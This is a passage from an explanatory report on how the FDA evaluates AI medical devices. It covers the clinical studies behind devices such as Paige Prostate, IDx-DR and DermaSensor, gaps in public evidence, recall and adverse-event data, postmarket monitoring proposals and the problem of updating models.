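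Without fixed numbers, companies have to guess what reviewers will accept. The FDA recommends that they set their own performance goals in advance and justify them clinically, for instance with published research. This gives them some freedom to choose a goal they already expect to meet. They can ask the agency for feedback on a study plan before they start, but that advice is normally confidential, so the next company with a similar product may have to ask the same questions. Published goals for each type of device would be more useful than one rule for all of them, at least for types where the FDA has already reviewed dozens of products.

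## How much evidence particular devices have needed

The FDA sets no fixed pass mark, so its past decisions are the best guide to what it will accept. It has generally asked for more realistic studies as software takes over more of a specialist's judgement. It allowed Viz.ai's stroke alert onto the market after tests on 300 stored scans, largely because a radiologist would still read every patient's scan. Software that influences or replaces a diagnosis has usually needed more evidence.

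### Paige Prostate: a second look for pathologists

Paige Prostate looks for cancer in digital images of prostate biopsy slides. The FDA granted it De Novo classification on 21 September 2021. A pathologist first examines the whole slide and forms an opinion, then switches on the software, which either marks the most suspicious spot or reports that it found nothing suspicious. If it marks a spot on a slide that the pathologist thought was clear, the pathologist looks again before making the final diagnosis.

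Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes a test of the software alone on 728 slides from different patients. Sensitivity was 94.5% and specificity 94.0%. The company counted a cancer slide as a miss if the software marked the wrong place, and 8 of the 17 misses were of this kind. Specificity was 96.7% on slides from the site that supplied the training data but 91.9% on slides from elsewhere. Blurred areas, pen marks and other artefacts caused the false alarms.

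The main evidence was a reader study in which 16 pathologists each assessed 527 slides, 171 of them with cancer, first alone and then immediately afterwards with the software. Average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, a gain of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). Specificity rose only slightly, from 88.4% to 89.5%.

Part of that gain comes from how the company scored the answers. Pathologists could choose "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer for more information", and a deferral counted as a positive. On average, each pathologist switched from "no cancer" to another answer on about 13 cancer slides, and about 11 of those switches were to a deferral. The software therefore mostly prompted pathologists to ask for another stain or a second opinion, which is still useful because it gives them another chance to find the cancer.

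The FDA expected the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower than 7.3%". The study did not let pathologists order the extra tests they would use in practice when in doubt. It also scored single slides, whereas a patient typically has 12 to 14 samples taken and cancer often appears in several of them. The company had also deliberately chosen tumours no larger than half a millimetre for about half of the cancer group.

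The gain also ranged from 0.6 to 24 points across pathologists. It averaged 8.0 points for the 14 generalists and 2.9 for the two specialists in urinary and genital disease. Nobody took a second look without the software, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from looking twice.

As with Viz.ai's alert, the specialist's own reading limits the harm of a miss, provided the pathologist is not reassured when the software flags nothing. The study also tested for this problem and found that, after seeing the software's result, each pathologist changed from "cancer" or "defer" to "no cancer" on an average of fewer than one of the 171 cancer slides.

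The special controls require makers of later products of this type to run a similar comparison of pathologists with and without the software, and to test the software on several scanners. They also require the labelling to tell pathologists to evaluate the slide fully themselves. When Paige tested its software with three scanners, the software gave the right answer every time for all 35 cancer slides, but for only 30 of the 36 benign ones.

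### Sepsis ImmunoScore and ArteraAI: predicting what happens next

Nobody can check a prediction immediately, the way a pathologist can check a mark on a slide. Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore estimates the risk that a hospital patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. MedTech Dive reports that it uses 22 measurements, including breathing rate, blood pressure and white blood cell count, and that it was the first AI tool the FDA had authorised for this purpose. In its decision letter of 2 April, the FDA (2024) put the device in Class II through De Novo.

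To validate such a score, a company has to record what happened to patients after each prediction and define sepsis consistently. A correct warning can look like a false alarm if doctors give antibiotics early and the patient never becomes seriously ill. Even an accurate score may not be useful if it arrives after staff have recognised the problem themselves.

The FDA limited the role of this type of device. Under the definition in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, the software may sound alarms, but it must not be the sole factor in deciding whether a patient has sepsis, and it is not for monitoring the response to treatment. The authorisation also set requirements that apply after release, according to a note by the law firm Akin Gump, *FDA Authorizes First AI-Enabled Test to Predict Sepsis* (2024).

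Hospitals were already using other sepsis prediction tools that the FDA had never reviewed. Prenosis had to submit evidence when the makers of those tools had not, because the rules on decision support were unsettled and because of how the FDA had enforced them. Risk doesn't explain the difference, since a missed case is just as dangerous whichever program misses it.

ArteraAI Prostate, which received De Novo classification in 2025, makes a much longer-term prediction about whether prostate cancer will spread or kill the patient. According to Innolitics, its developers trained the model on data from several randomised trials and other clinical studies, using cancer spread and cancer deaths as the correct answers. This required patients whom researchers had followed long enough for these events to occur, whereas Paige could take its answers from pathology reports.

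Completed trials let a company obtain such data without waiting years for results from new patients. But the original researchers had randomly assigned patients to treatments, not to care with or without ArteraAI, so the data can show whether the software's predictions come true but not whether patients live longer when doctors use it.

### IDx-DR: a test without a specialist

IDx-DR, the retinal test for people with diabetes, needed a more realistic study because no eye specialist reads the photographs. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which the company ran in 10 primary care practices in 2017 with 900 people who had diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Abràmoff was a director of the company, which funded the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the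 company until the trial ended.

The staff who took the photographs had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training, so the trial tested the whole process, including whether a beginner could take a usable picture. For the reference standard, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same patients' eyes, and three expert readers at a separate centre graded them.

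The researchers could fully analyse 819 participants. The software identified 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy (87.4% sensitivity) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5% specificity). A nearly identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the stricter reference standard, less experienced photographers and a less selected group of patients. If a company had submitted only the laboratory figure, the FDA would have greatly overestimated the software's sensitivity in a clinic.

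The FDA summary gives performance thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Both measured results exceeded these thresholds, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to about 82%, so the trial did not establish that true sensitivity is above 85%. The trial's formal statistical test only required ruling out a sensitivity of 75% or lower and a specificity of 77.5% or lower.

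Missing results add to the uncertainty. The reading centre could not grade 40 participants. If every one of those grades had contradicted the software's result, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Another 33 people had a grade but no usable result from the software, and 10 of them had the disease. The labelling says to retest such patients or refer them to an eye specialist, so a failed photograph should not lead anyone to assume they are free of the disease.

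This formula gives the positive predictive value, which falls as a disease becomes rarer:

(sensitivity × disease rate) ÷ [sensitivity × disease rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − disease rate)]

In the trial, 198 of 819 people had the disease, or 24.2% (the paper prints 23.8%). The rate was this high partly because the researchers sought out people with high blood sugar to find enough cases. Among the 500 analysed participants recruited without this strategy, the rate was 19.4%. The table applies the reported sensitivity and specificity to both rates and to a hypothetical clinic where 5% have the disease.

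| Disease rate | Correct positives per 10,000 people | False positives per 10,000 people | Positive predictive value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 24.2% (whole trial) | 2,115 | 796 | 73% |
| 19.4% (ordinary recruitment) | 1,696 | 846 | 67% |
| 5% (hypothetical clinic) | 437 | 998 | 30% |

In the third group, where 5% of people have the disease, seven of every ten people the software refers do not have it. A clinic that already screens its patients every year could easily have a rate this low, because it would have found most of the existing cases. Negative results are more reliable at this rate. Less than 1% of people with a negative result have the disease, compared with about 4% in the trial.

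The FDA judged false positives tolerable because people with diabetes should see an eye specialist every year anyway. It was also less worried about missed cases than it might have been for another disease, because retinopathy usually progresses slowly and a later test can catch it. According to Innolitics, the authorisation covers only one camera model. The special controls require a training programme, a test of whether the training works, and data on how results vary between operators and cameras. They also require a protocol for deciding when a change to the device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

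Having a predicate has reduced the need for new clinical data for later versions of IDx-DR, but competitors have still run their own studies. An updated IDx-DR, cleared in June 2021, needed no new clinical data, according to Innolitics. For another version, Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* describes a reanalysis of 850 participants from the original trial. The competitor Eyenuk ran a prospective trial of 655 people before its 2020 clearance, according to Innolitics, and the maker of AEYE-DS, another eye test, studied 531 people before clearance in 2022.

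Targets differed between companies. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* reports that the product had to exceed 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity, so its target was lower than IDx-DR's for finding disease and higher for avoiding false alarms.

### DermaSensor: skin cancer checks by non-specialists

DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines light into a mole or other skin lesion and analyses the light that scatters back. Its result is either "monitor" or "investigate further". The FDA granted it De Novo classification on 12 January 2024. It is intended to help doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient with a lesion they have already found suspicious.

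The pivotal study covered 1,579 lesions in 1,005 people at 22 primary care sites in the United States and Australia, and doctors biopsied every lesion. According to Innolitics' *DermaSensor*, 224 lesions were high-risk, meaning one of three skin cancers or a severely abnormal mole. The device flagged 95.5% of these, compared with 83.0% for the primary care doctors. But its specificity was 20.7%, compared with 54.2% for the doctors, so it flagged almost four out of five harmless lesions.

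One of the study's main targets was for sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 100%, which any test slightly better than chance can achieve. A device that flagged 95.5% of lesions at random would have a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 4.5%, which add up to exactly 100%. The other main target, higher sensitivity than the doctors, was more demanding, but a device could meet it by flagging more lesions of every kind.

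The FDA accepted the low specificity mainly because a missed cancer, especially a melanoma, is far more harmful than an unnecessary referral. A positive result sends the patient to a dermatologist, who can still decide against surgery. The primary care doctor can also overrule the device. In a reader study, 108 primary care doctors assessed 50 lesions from photographs, with and without the device's result. Using the device raised their sensitivity from 82.0% to 91.4% and lowered their specificity from 44.2% to 32.4%, which is still well above the device's own 20.7%.

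Comparing the doctors and the device at the same sensitivity is fairer. According to the FDA summary, doctors who flagged enough lesions to catch 95.5% of the high-risk ones would have an estimated specificity of about 9%, less than half the device's. The device therefore provides some diagnostic information rather than just making doctors more cautious.

If 1,000 lesions contained the same share of high-risk ones as the pivotal study, the changes seen in the reader study would mean about 13 more high-risk lesions referred, but also about 100 more harmless ones. That is probably a good tradeoff if dermatologists have room for the extra patients, but a worse one if longer waits delay care for someone with melanoma.

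A positive result also raises the probability that a lesion is high-risk only slightly, from about 14% to about 17% in the pivotal study. A negative result is more informative. The company DermaSensor reports that only 3.4% of lesions with a "monitor" result were malignant. But when researchers scanned 64 lesions repeatedly, a second scan confirmed a negative result only 46% of the time. The FDA considered this reproducibility acceptable alongside the clinical results and had the company include it in the labelling.

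The argument from melanoma has a further weakness, because the device detected melanoma least well. It flagged 24 of 29 melanomas (83%), compared with about 98% of each of the other two cancers. It flagged 37 of 41 (90%) when the analysis included severely abnormal moles and excluded patients under 40, whom DermaSensor's authorisation does not cover.

The company ran two further reader studies to check that the device did not make doctors worse at assessing melanoma and similar lesions. With the device, sensitivity for melanoma rose from 68.8% to 75.4% among the 77 doctors in one study and from 70.2% to 79.1% among the 118 in the other, but specificity fell in both.

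Little of the evidence came from people with darker skin, and 97% of participants in the pivotal study were white. Among patients with the three darkest of six skin types, the device flagged 10 of 12 melanomas or severely abnormal moles, and the doctors flagged 8. The FDA thought this suggested a margin of safety, but with only 12 lesions, the 95% confidence interval for the share the device would flag runs from about 55% to 95%. Under the labelling, doctors should rely mainly on their own concern when deciding whether to refer these patients for suspicious pigmented lesions.

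### Skin devices that needed premarket approval

Two earlier skin devices reached the market through PMA. MelaFind, approved in 2011, takes images at several wavelengths of light, and Nevisense, approved in 2017, measures how skin conducts electricity. Both help dermatologists decide whether to take a biopsy. Nevisense had 96% sensitivity and 34% specificity for melanoma, according to Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care*. MelaFind's specificity was only about 10%, and its maker discontinued it after it led to unnecessary biopsies.

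The FDA moved both devices to Class II in an order that took effect on 24 April 2026 (*General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices*, Federal Register, 2026). Most members of an advisory panel had said in 2022 that the FDA needed more information about how such devices perform in real use. The agency replied that it had enough from MelaFind's approval file, published studies and its databases of adverse events and recalls, and that the law allows it to base special controls on a single device.

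Makers of new devices of this type no longer have to submit a full account of their manufacturing methods or file the annual reports that a PMA requires. But the clinical requirements are stricter than for many other Class II devices. The software must detect at least 90% of lesions that are likely to spread, unless the company can justify a lower figure clinically. Dermatologists must also be more accurate with the device than without it. And the company must collect data after release unless the FDA decides that the earlier evidence makes this unnecessary. In the Federal Register order, the FDA suggests enrolling the first patient within six months after it approves the study protocol and the last within three years.

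### What risk explains and what precedent explains

The table compares the clinical studies of five devices. All five are in Class II.

| Device and role | Legal class | Study type | Patients | Main result |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Paige Prostate: prompts a pathologist to look again | II | Reader study on stored slides | 527 | Pathologists' sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8% |
| DermaSensor: helps non-dermatologists decide on referral | II | Prospective accuracy study, plus three reader studies | 1,005 | Sensitivity 95.5%, specificity 20.7% |
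| IDx-DR: detects eye disease without a specialist | II | Prospective trial in primary care | 900 enrolled, 819 analysed | Sensitivity 87.4%, specificity 89.5% |
| Eyenuk's eye test: same role as IDx-DR | II | Prospective trial | 655 | Sensitivity 92.9% to 100%, specificity 85.2% to 92.0%, depending on the group |
| AEYE-DS: same role as IDx-DR | II | Clinical study | 531 | Sensitivity 93.0%, specificity 91.4% |

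Risk explains the type of study fairly well. Paige could use stored slides because a pathologist had already examined them, while IDx had to test its device on new patients, with inexperienced photographers, because no specialist would catch a mistake. DermaSensor falls between the two because its users can overrule it but are not experts in skin cancer, so the company tested the device on new patients and also studied the decisions doctors made with it. The extra studies of melanoma also reflect risk, since melanoma is the most likely of the three cancers to spread and kill.

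Risk explains the number of patients less well, because the total also depends on how common the disease is and whether the company seeks out patients who have it. DermaSensor's study had the most participants of any in the table but only 29 melanomas. The drop from 900 participants for IDx-DR to 531 for AEYE-DS therefore doesn't show that the FDA lowered its standard once a predicate existed.

The legal class depended more on precedent. From January 2024 to April 2026, MelaFind and Nevisense, skin devices for dermatologists, were in Class III, while DermaSensor, for doctors with less training in skin cancer, was in Class II. Risk alone does not explain this well, because a dermatologist is better placed to notice a wrong answer. MelaFind and Nevisense were in Class III because the FDA had approved them through PMA and had not yet reclassified them. DermaSensor's maker asked the FDA to create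 a new Class II device type for different users.

A predicate helped a company more when it was the company's own device. The maker of IDx-DR could update its product without a new trial because it already had clinical data on its own software. Competitors could also use IDx-DR as a predicate, but the special controls still required clinical results for their own software. This distinction is sensible as long as the updated software works like the version in the original trial.

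When the FDA published its March 2026 order, it had not authorised any phone or web app that lets people check their own skin for cancer. The advisory panel had said that software working alone should meet higher sensitivity and specificity thresholds than software that assists a doctor. The existing skin devices would be poor precedents for such an app, because their studies relied on a doctor to choose which lesions to test.

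## Gaps in the evidence and performance after release

The FDA published detailed accounts of the studies behind Paige Prostate, IDx-DR and DermaSensor, each of which created a new type of device. Most AI devices have a much less detailed public record. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found FDA decision summaries, which give the agency's reasoning and the evidence behind it, for only 46 of 903 devices. For the rest, outsiders depend mostly on the shorter summaries that accompany 510(k) clearances.

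### What the public record contains

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the same 903 devices, all those on the FDA's list up to 31 August 2024. They searched the agency's public documents for a clinical performance study, which tests how well a device diagnoses or predicts. They found one for 505 devices (56%), an explicit statement that none had been done for 218 (24%), and no information for 180 (20%).

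The public descriptions of those 505 studies were often very brief. In 259 cases, the researchers could not tell how the company had designed the study. Of the rest, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomisation, and 12 were randomised. Only 183 descriptions reported sensitivity. Even fewer included subgroup information, with 145 covering sex and 117 covering age.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Of these summaries, 47% lacked the study design, 53% lacked the sample size and 96% lacked the patients' demographic characteristics. Among those that gave a sample size, the median was 300 and the range was 5 to 374,160. Six devices had data from randomised trials, and three had results on patient outcomes such as survival.

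Companies gave separate results for subgroups such as men and women for 19% of the devices cleared from 2021 onwards, up from 3% of earlier ones. But the share of devices with results from a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

Earlier studies raised similar concerns. In 2021, Wu and colleagues found little prospective evidence for an earlier group of devices, and in 2024, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reported that some authorised AI tools had no clinical validation.

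In the most recent count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) covered every AI device on the list up to 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, 12 of which had posted results. Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for health outcomes. Only three mainly measured something that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the 34 trials.

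The title is stronger than the method supports. The researchers found trials by following registry links in the FDA's 510(k) summaries, so they would have missed any trial that a summary did not link to. They also ran an automated search of the medical literature using device names and outcome terms. The true number could therefore be higher than the three they found, but it would have to be many times higher to change the overall conclusion.

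### Missing reports and missing studies

All of these reviews rely on public documents, and FDA reviewers see much more than the public does. They may have known a sample size that the public summary omits. Some devices also don't need a clinical study. Windecker and colleagues give the example of software that generates work lists and links scans in a hospital's image archive. So the lack of a reported study for 44% of devices doesn't mean they all reached the market untested, and the missing demographic figures don't show that companies tested their devices on groups that lacked diversity.

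The 218 explicit statements are stronger evidence that the FDA received no clinical study, because a company is unlikely to have submitted one while stating publicly that there was none. They still don't show that the FDA made a mistake, because the researchers did not sort the devices by whether they needed a clinical study.

The objection also does little to explain the shortage of outcome trials, because companies usually register such trials publicly and have strong commercial reasons to advertise good results. The shortage is also consistent with what the FDA requires. Its special controls for radiology software require effective triage or better reading by doctors, but not proof that patients live longer.

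The lack of public information is a problem even if the FDA has the evidence on file. A hospital that treats mostly people over 80 can't check whether a product works for them if the only relevant results are in a confidential submission. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that missing publications don't necessarily mean deficient oversight but do prevent clinicians from judging a device independently. The FDA could fix much of this without requiring new studies by having companies publish a standard set of facts about the studies they already submit.

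### What recalls reveal

Recall data come from a separate FDA database, so they don't depend on how much a company put in its summary. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to that database in November 2024. It counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single fault could produce several. Sixty devices (6.3%) had 182 recall events, and 109 of those involved diagnostic or measurement errors.

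Companies began 79 of these recalls (43%) within 12 months of clearance, about double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. The 43% is a share of recalls, and an estimated 96.6% of AI devices had no recall in their first year. Part of the difference may arise because many AI devices are too new to have had late recalls.

Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), which suggests that better studies would have caught the faults before release. The analysis adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware. The figures from Ren and colleagues show why this omission matters.

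| Group of devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Explicitly no clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information on a clinical study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices with no clinical study had three times the recall rate of devices with one. But products that included hardware had almost six times the recall rate of software alone, and a scanner with an AI feature can be recalled because of a part unrelated to the AI. When Ren and colleagues analysed all the characteristics together, devices with no information on a study had 1.39 times the risk of devices with a study, but the 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52 is compatible with no effect. They still treated the result as evidence of higher risk because their threshold was an 80% probability. The effect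 of hardware was much clearer, at 4.45 times the risk (1.92 to 10.66).

*Benefit-Risk Reporting* counted 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributed three-quarters of them to software. Its examples include software that could bring up another patient's scans, images that appeared the wrong way round and a system that was slow to start. Only one example was attributed to low sensitivity, which delayed diagnosis and treatment. Most of the examples are ordinary programming faults that a larger clinical study might not have revealed. These studies don't establish that thin evidence leads to recalls, though the claim is plausible.

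### Duties once a device is on sale

The main reporting duty comes from 21 CFR Part 803, a binding regulation described by Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, or five if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Poor design, poor labelling and user error can all make an event reportable. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

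Under a separate regulation, 21 CFR Part 806, a company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within 10 working days. Many recalls are corrections, so the device may stay in use while the company sends out a software update. The FDA also sorts recalls into three classes, numbered in the opposite order to the device classes. Class I recalls are the most serious, and a Class II device can have one.

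A company can also improve a model through an ordinary update without calling it a recall. Lee and colleagues could not count such updates, so a drop in accuracy that a company noticed and fixed by retraining its model might not appear in the recall figures.

The third set of duties comes from the Quality Management System Regulation, 21 CFR Part 820, which has followed the ISO 13485 standard since February 2026. The company must have procedures for gathering feedback on its devices, investigating complaints, correcting the causes of problems and controlling design changes. FDA inspectors can check whether it follows them. These duties also apply to AI devices, but the regulation does not require a company to measure its model's sensitivity after release. A company that waits for complaints may not know that its software has become less accurate, even if it handles complaints well.

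### Why gradual failures escape the reports

Adverse event reports work best when software visibly fails, and a drop in accuracy is harder to notice. If a model goes from missing 10 cancers in 100 to missing 20, it looks the same in daily use, and each miss resembles those the company disclosed in its labelling.

Babic and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the program has not malfunctioned, because its estimate allowed a 20% chance of that. If it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong. A report about one patient could not reveal this error, and the regulation requires only reports about individual events.

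One study linked 823 AI devices to 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023. About 63% of the reports concerned just two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Radiology triage software (product code QAS) had two reports. Viz.ai's stroke alert missed about 12 of every 100 blockages in its main test, so products of this kind must have missed far more than two in practice. The makers did not necessarily break any rule by leaving these misses unreported, since a miss within the expected error rate isn't obviously a malfunction. But the near-absence of reports is almost useless as a measure of the software's accuracy.

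The reports also lack details that would help investigate an AI failure. None of the 943 included the location of the event, although a model's accuracy can depend on where a hospital uses it. In 73%, it was unclear whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general.

An event can be categorized as a death or injury even when the device did not cause it. Both deaths in the sample involved users of the glucose monitor, and both reports indicated that the monitor was not responsible. In another case, a heart analysis missed a patient's disease and the company reported an injury, but after investigating, it blamed a human analyst and not the software. Counting reports can therefore overstate the harm from some AI products and miss almost all of it in others.

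Babic and colleagues propose that makers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes in their training data or in the conditions in which customers use the device. Makers would also check whether similar patients get similar answers. This would produce the data on groups of patients that the current system lacks. The researchers accept that a maker can't report a change in a hospital's patients without knowing about it.

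### Injuries in sinus surgery

Even when the harm is obvious, the reports rarely show whether AI caused it. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. TruDi had been on sale for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021. Until then, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, describing at least 10 injured patients. Most of those injuries allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's position.

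Two patients who had strokes after damage to a carotid artery are suing in Texas, alleging that the AI in TruDi contributed. One of them claims that Acclarent, which sold the device, aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new features. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Acclarent's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the device or its AI with the injuries.

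The rise from eight reports to at least 100 warrants investigation, but it is weak evidence of a cause. No public figure exists for the number of operations, which may have grown considerably. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and publicity or a lawsuit can prompt more reports. An investigator would need the injury rate per operation before and after the change and a record of what the screen showed the surgeon, but the adverse event system collects neither.

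Other companies also dispute what the reports mean. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed abnormal rhythm, and that some of the others came from data display problems. It declined to explain every case fully. A 2025 report alleged that Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound program, labelled fetal structures wrongly. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue.

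The reporters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming, so the total is a poor measure of harm from AI.

### The FDA's 2025 request for comment

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in ordinary use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) has the same standing as a discussion paper and proposes no policy. The agency acknowledged that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks, and that these methods are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked which measures and data sources people use, what should trigger a closer look, how users affect performance and what hinders monitoring.

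MedTech Dive reported more than 100 comments. AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, argued that the quality system regulation already provides "robust mechanisms" for surveillance and that duplicate rules could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association wanted special monitoring only in special circumstances. It suggested that locked models, which don't change by themselves, may not need any.

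That suggestion would exempt almost the whole market, since the FDA had authorised no unlocked AI devices as of November 2024. It also overlooks the risk that locked models can drift too. AdvaMed's argument is better, because the quality system rules do require companies to act on problems they find, although the rules are much less specific about how thoroughly companies must look for them.

Patients asked for openness about monitoring and for broader measures of harm. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patient group, said that people experience an AI error as extra visits, extra tests or confusion about a changed care plan. These burdens seldom appear in the usual performance figures, and most would not qualify as a serious injury.

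The FDA does not appear to have turned the comments into a new requirement. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reported that the agency's January 2025 draft guidance had already said makers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance. Even a final version of the guidance would not bind companies. When the FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition in April 2026, it cited the limits of monitoring after release as one reason to keep review before sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Those limits would matter even more if the FDA accepted greater uncertainty before release for some generative AI devices, as it suggested in August 2026 that it might.

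The agency has also lost some of the staff who would do this work. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA research unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, as did roughly ten of the about 30 people at the Digital Health Center of Excellence. The health department replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards as before and is still recruiting.

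### Makers or hospitals

The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argues that manufacturers should monitor their devices because they are responsible for the products they sell, and because hospitals often can't see enough of how a model works to find its flaws. Rural and other poorly funded hospitals may have no staff to do the monitoring. The association wants the FDA to require monitoring that ranges from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on risk, and to add fields for AI-specific problems to the adverse event form. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors, rather than surgeons, to do the monitoring.

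Another reason to put makers in charge of monitoring is that they can pool results from many hospitals and detect a decline sooner. If a program's sensitivity drops from 87% to 80%, a hospital would need about 200 patients with confirmed disease to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At five such patients a month, that would take more than three years. A maker that collects results from 50 similar hospitals would have enough cases within a month.

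The maker usually doesn't have the biopsy reports and later diagnoses needed to check the software's accuracy after release. The hospital holds these records, and it also knows when it has bought a new scanner or opened a clinic in a different neighbourhood. Pooled figures can also hide a failure at one site. If sensitivity falls to 50% at one of 50 equally busy hospitals and stays at 87% in the others, the overall figure falls by less than one percentage point.

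The American College of Radiology (2025) therefore favours local testing combined with a national registry. It describes hospitals that introduce a product over about three to six months, trying it first on cases with known answers and then on a limited number of current patients before releasing it to all their doctors. Hospitals should check the product again when they get a new software version or new equipment, or when their patient population changes. The college's registry, Assess-AI, automatically compares the software's output with radiologists' final reports, and each site's results with national results. Patients' identities stay with the hospital.

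This design can miss errors when the software influences the radiologist. If a radiologist misses a tumour because the program didn't mark it, the report and the program agree, and the registry records a success. Agreement with the doctor is a reasonable warning signal but a poor reference standard, so a registry also needs later diagnoses or independent readings for at least a sample of cases. The college plans to collect more data from patient records. It also acknowledges that risk scores and some measurements are hard to monitor, because a radiologist can't confirm them by looking at the scan.

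The college wants the FDA to count participation in a registry towards makers' obligations. Hospitals would supply the outcomes and report local changes, while the maker would analyse the data and correct the product. This is probably the most practical division of the work, provided the maker remains legally responsible for the result and helps pay for the monitoring. If hospitals have to bear the cost, those least able to afford it will either use AI without monitoring it or go without AI. The American Hospital Association says many already go without AI.

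The FDA can start requiring monitoring without a universal rule by writing it into the special controls for one type of device at a time, as it did in April 2026 for optical devices that help dermatologists assess possible skin cancer. Autonomous tests such as IDx-DR would be sensible to cover next, because no specialist reads the image, so a drop in accuracy could go unnoticed for the longest.

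## Planned changes to software after release

A company that finds its software has become less accurate will usually want to retrain the model. FDA regulations require a new 510(k) before the company makes a major change to a cleared device's intended use or a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The threshold is lower for a device with premarket approval (PMA), for which any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally requires a PMA supplement. The company can make smaller changes without asking the FDA first, as long as it documents them.

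Retraining can alter a model's answer for any patient, so it may well count as a significant change. A 510(k) for an AI device typically takes about five months, so a company that retrained its model every three months would have the next version ready before the FDA had decided on the last one. Authorising only the version the FDA reviewed may leave patients with a model that is getting worse, but letting the model change freely may leave them with one the FDA has not assessed. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI and the practice of medicine, calls this dilemma "the update problem".

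### Four kinds of model

How serious this problem is depends on how the software changes.

| Kind of model | How it changes | What the maker can test before use |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | It stays the same until the maker replaces it | The exact version that patients will get |
| Periodically retrained | The maker trains a new version and releases it, perhaps once a year | Each new version |
| Adapted to a site | The maker adjusts the model to one hospital's patients or equipment | Each hospital's version, often on few patients |
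| Continuously learning | The software updates itself from new data during use | The rules for updating, but not every version they will produce |

These kinds overlap. A periodically retrained model is locked between releases, and so is a site's own version if only the maker changes it. In its guidance, the FDA therefore asks separately whether people or software make the updates and whether every customer gets the same one.

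Adapting a model to a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data could correct for the difference, but the adapted model is hard to test. If the hospital confirms 60 cases of a disease in a year and its version of the software detects 90% of them, the margin of error for that detection rate is almost 8 percentage points in either direction.

### From the 2019 proposal to a statute

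In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper that proposed reviewing some changes in advance. A company would submit "pre-specifications" describing the changes it planned and an "algorithm change protocol" describing how it would make and test them. The company would also monitor the software in ordinary use and report to the FDA, and a change in intended use would require a new review, according to *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

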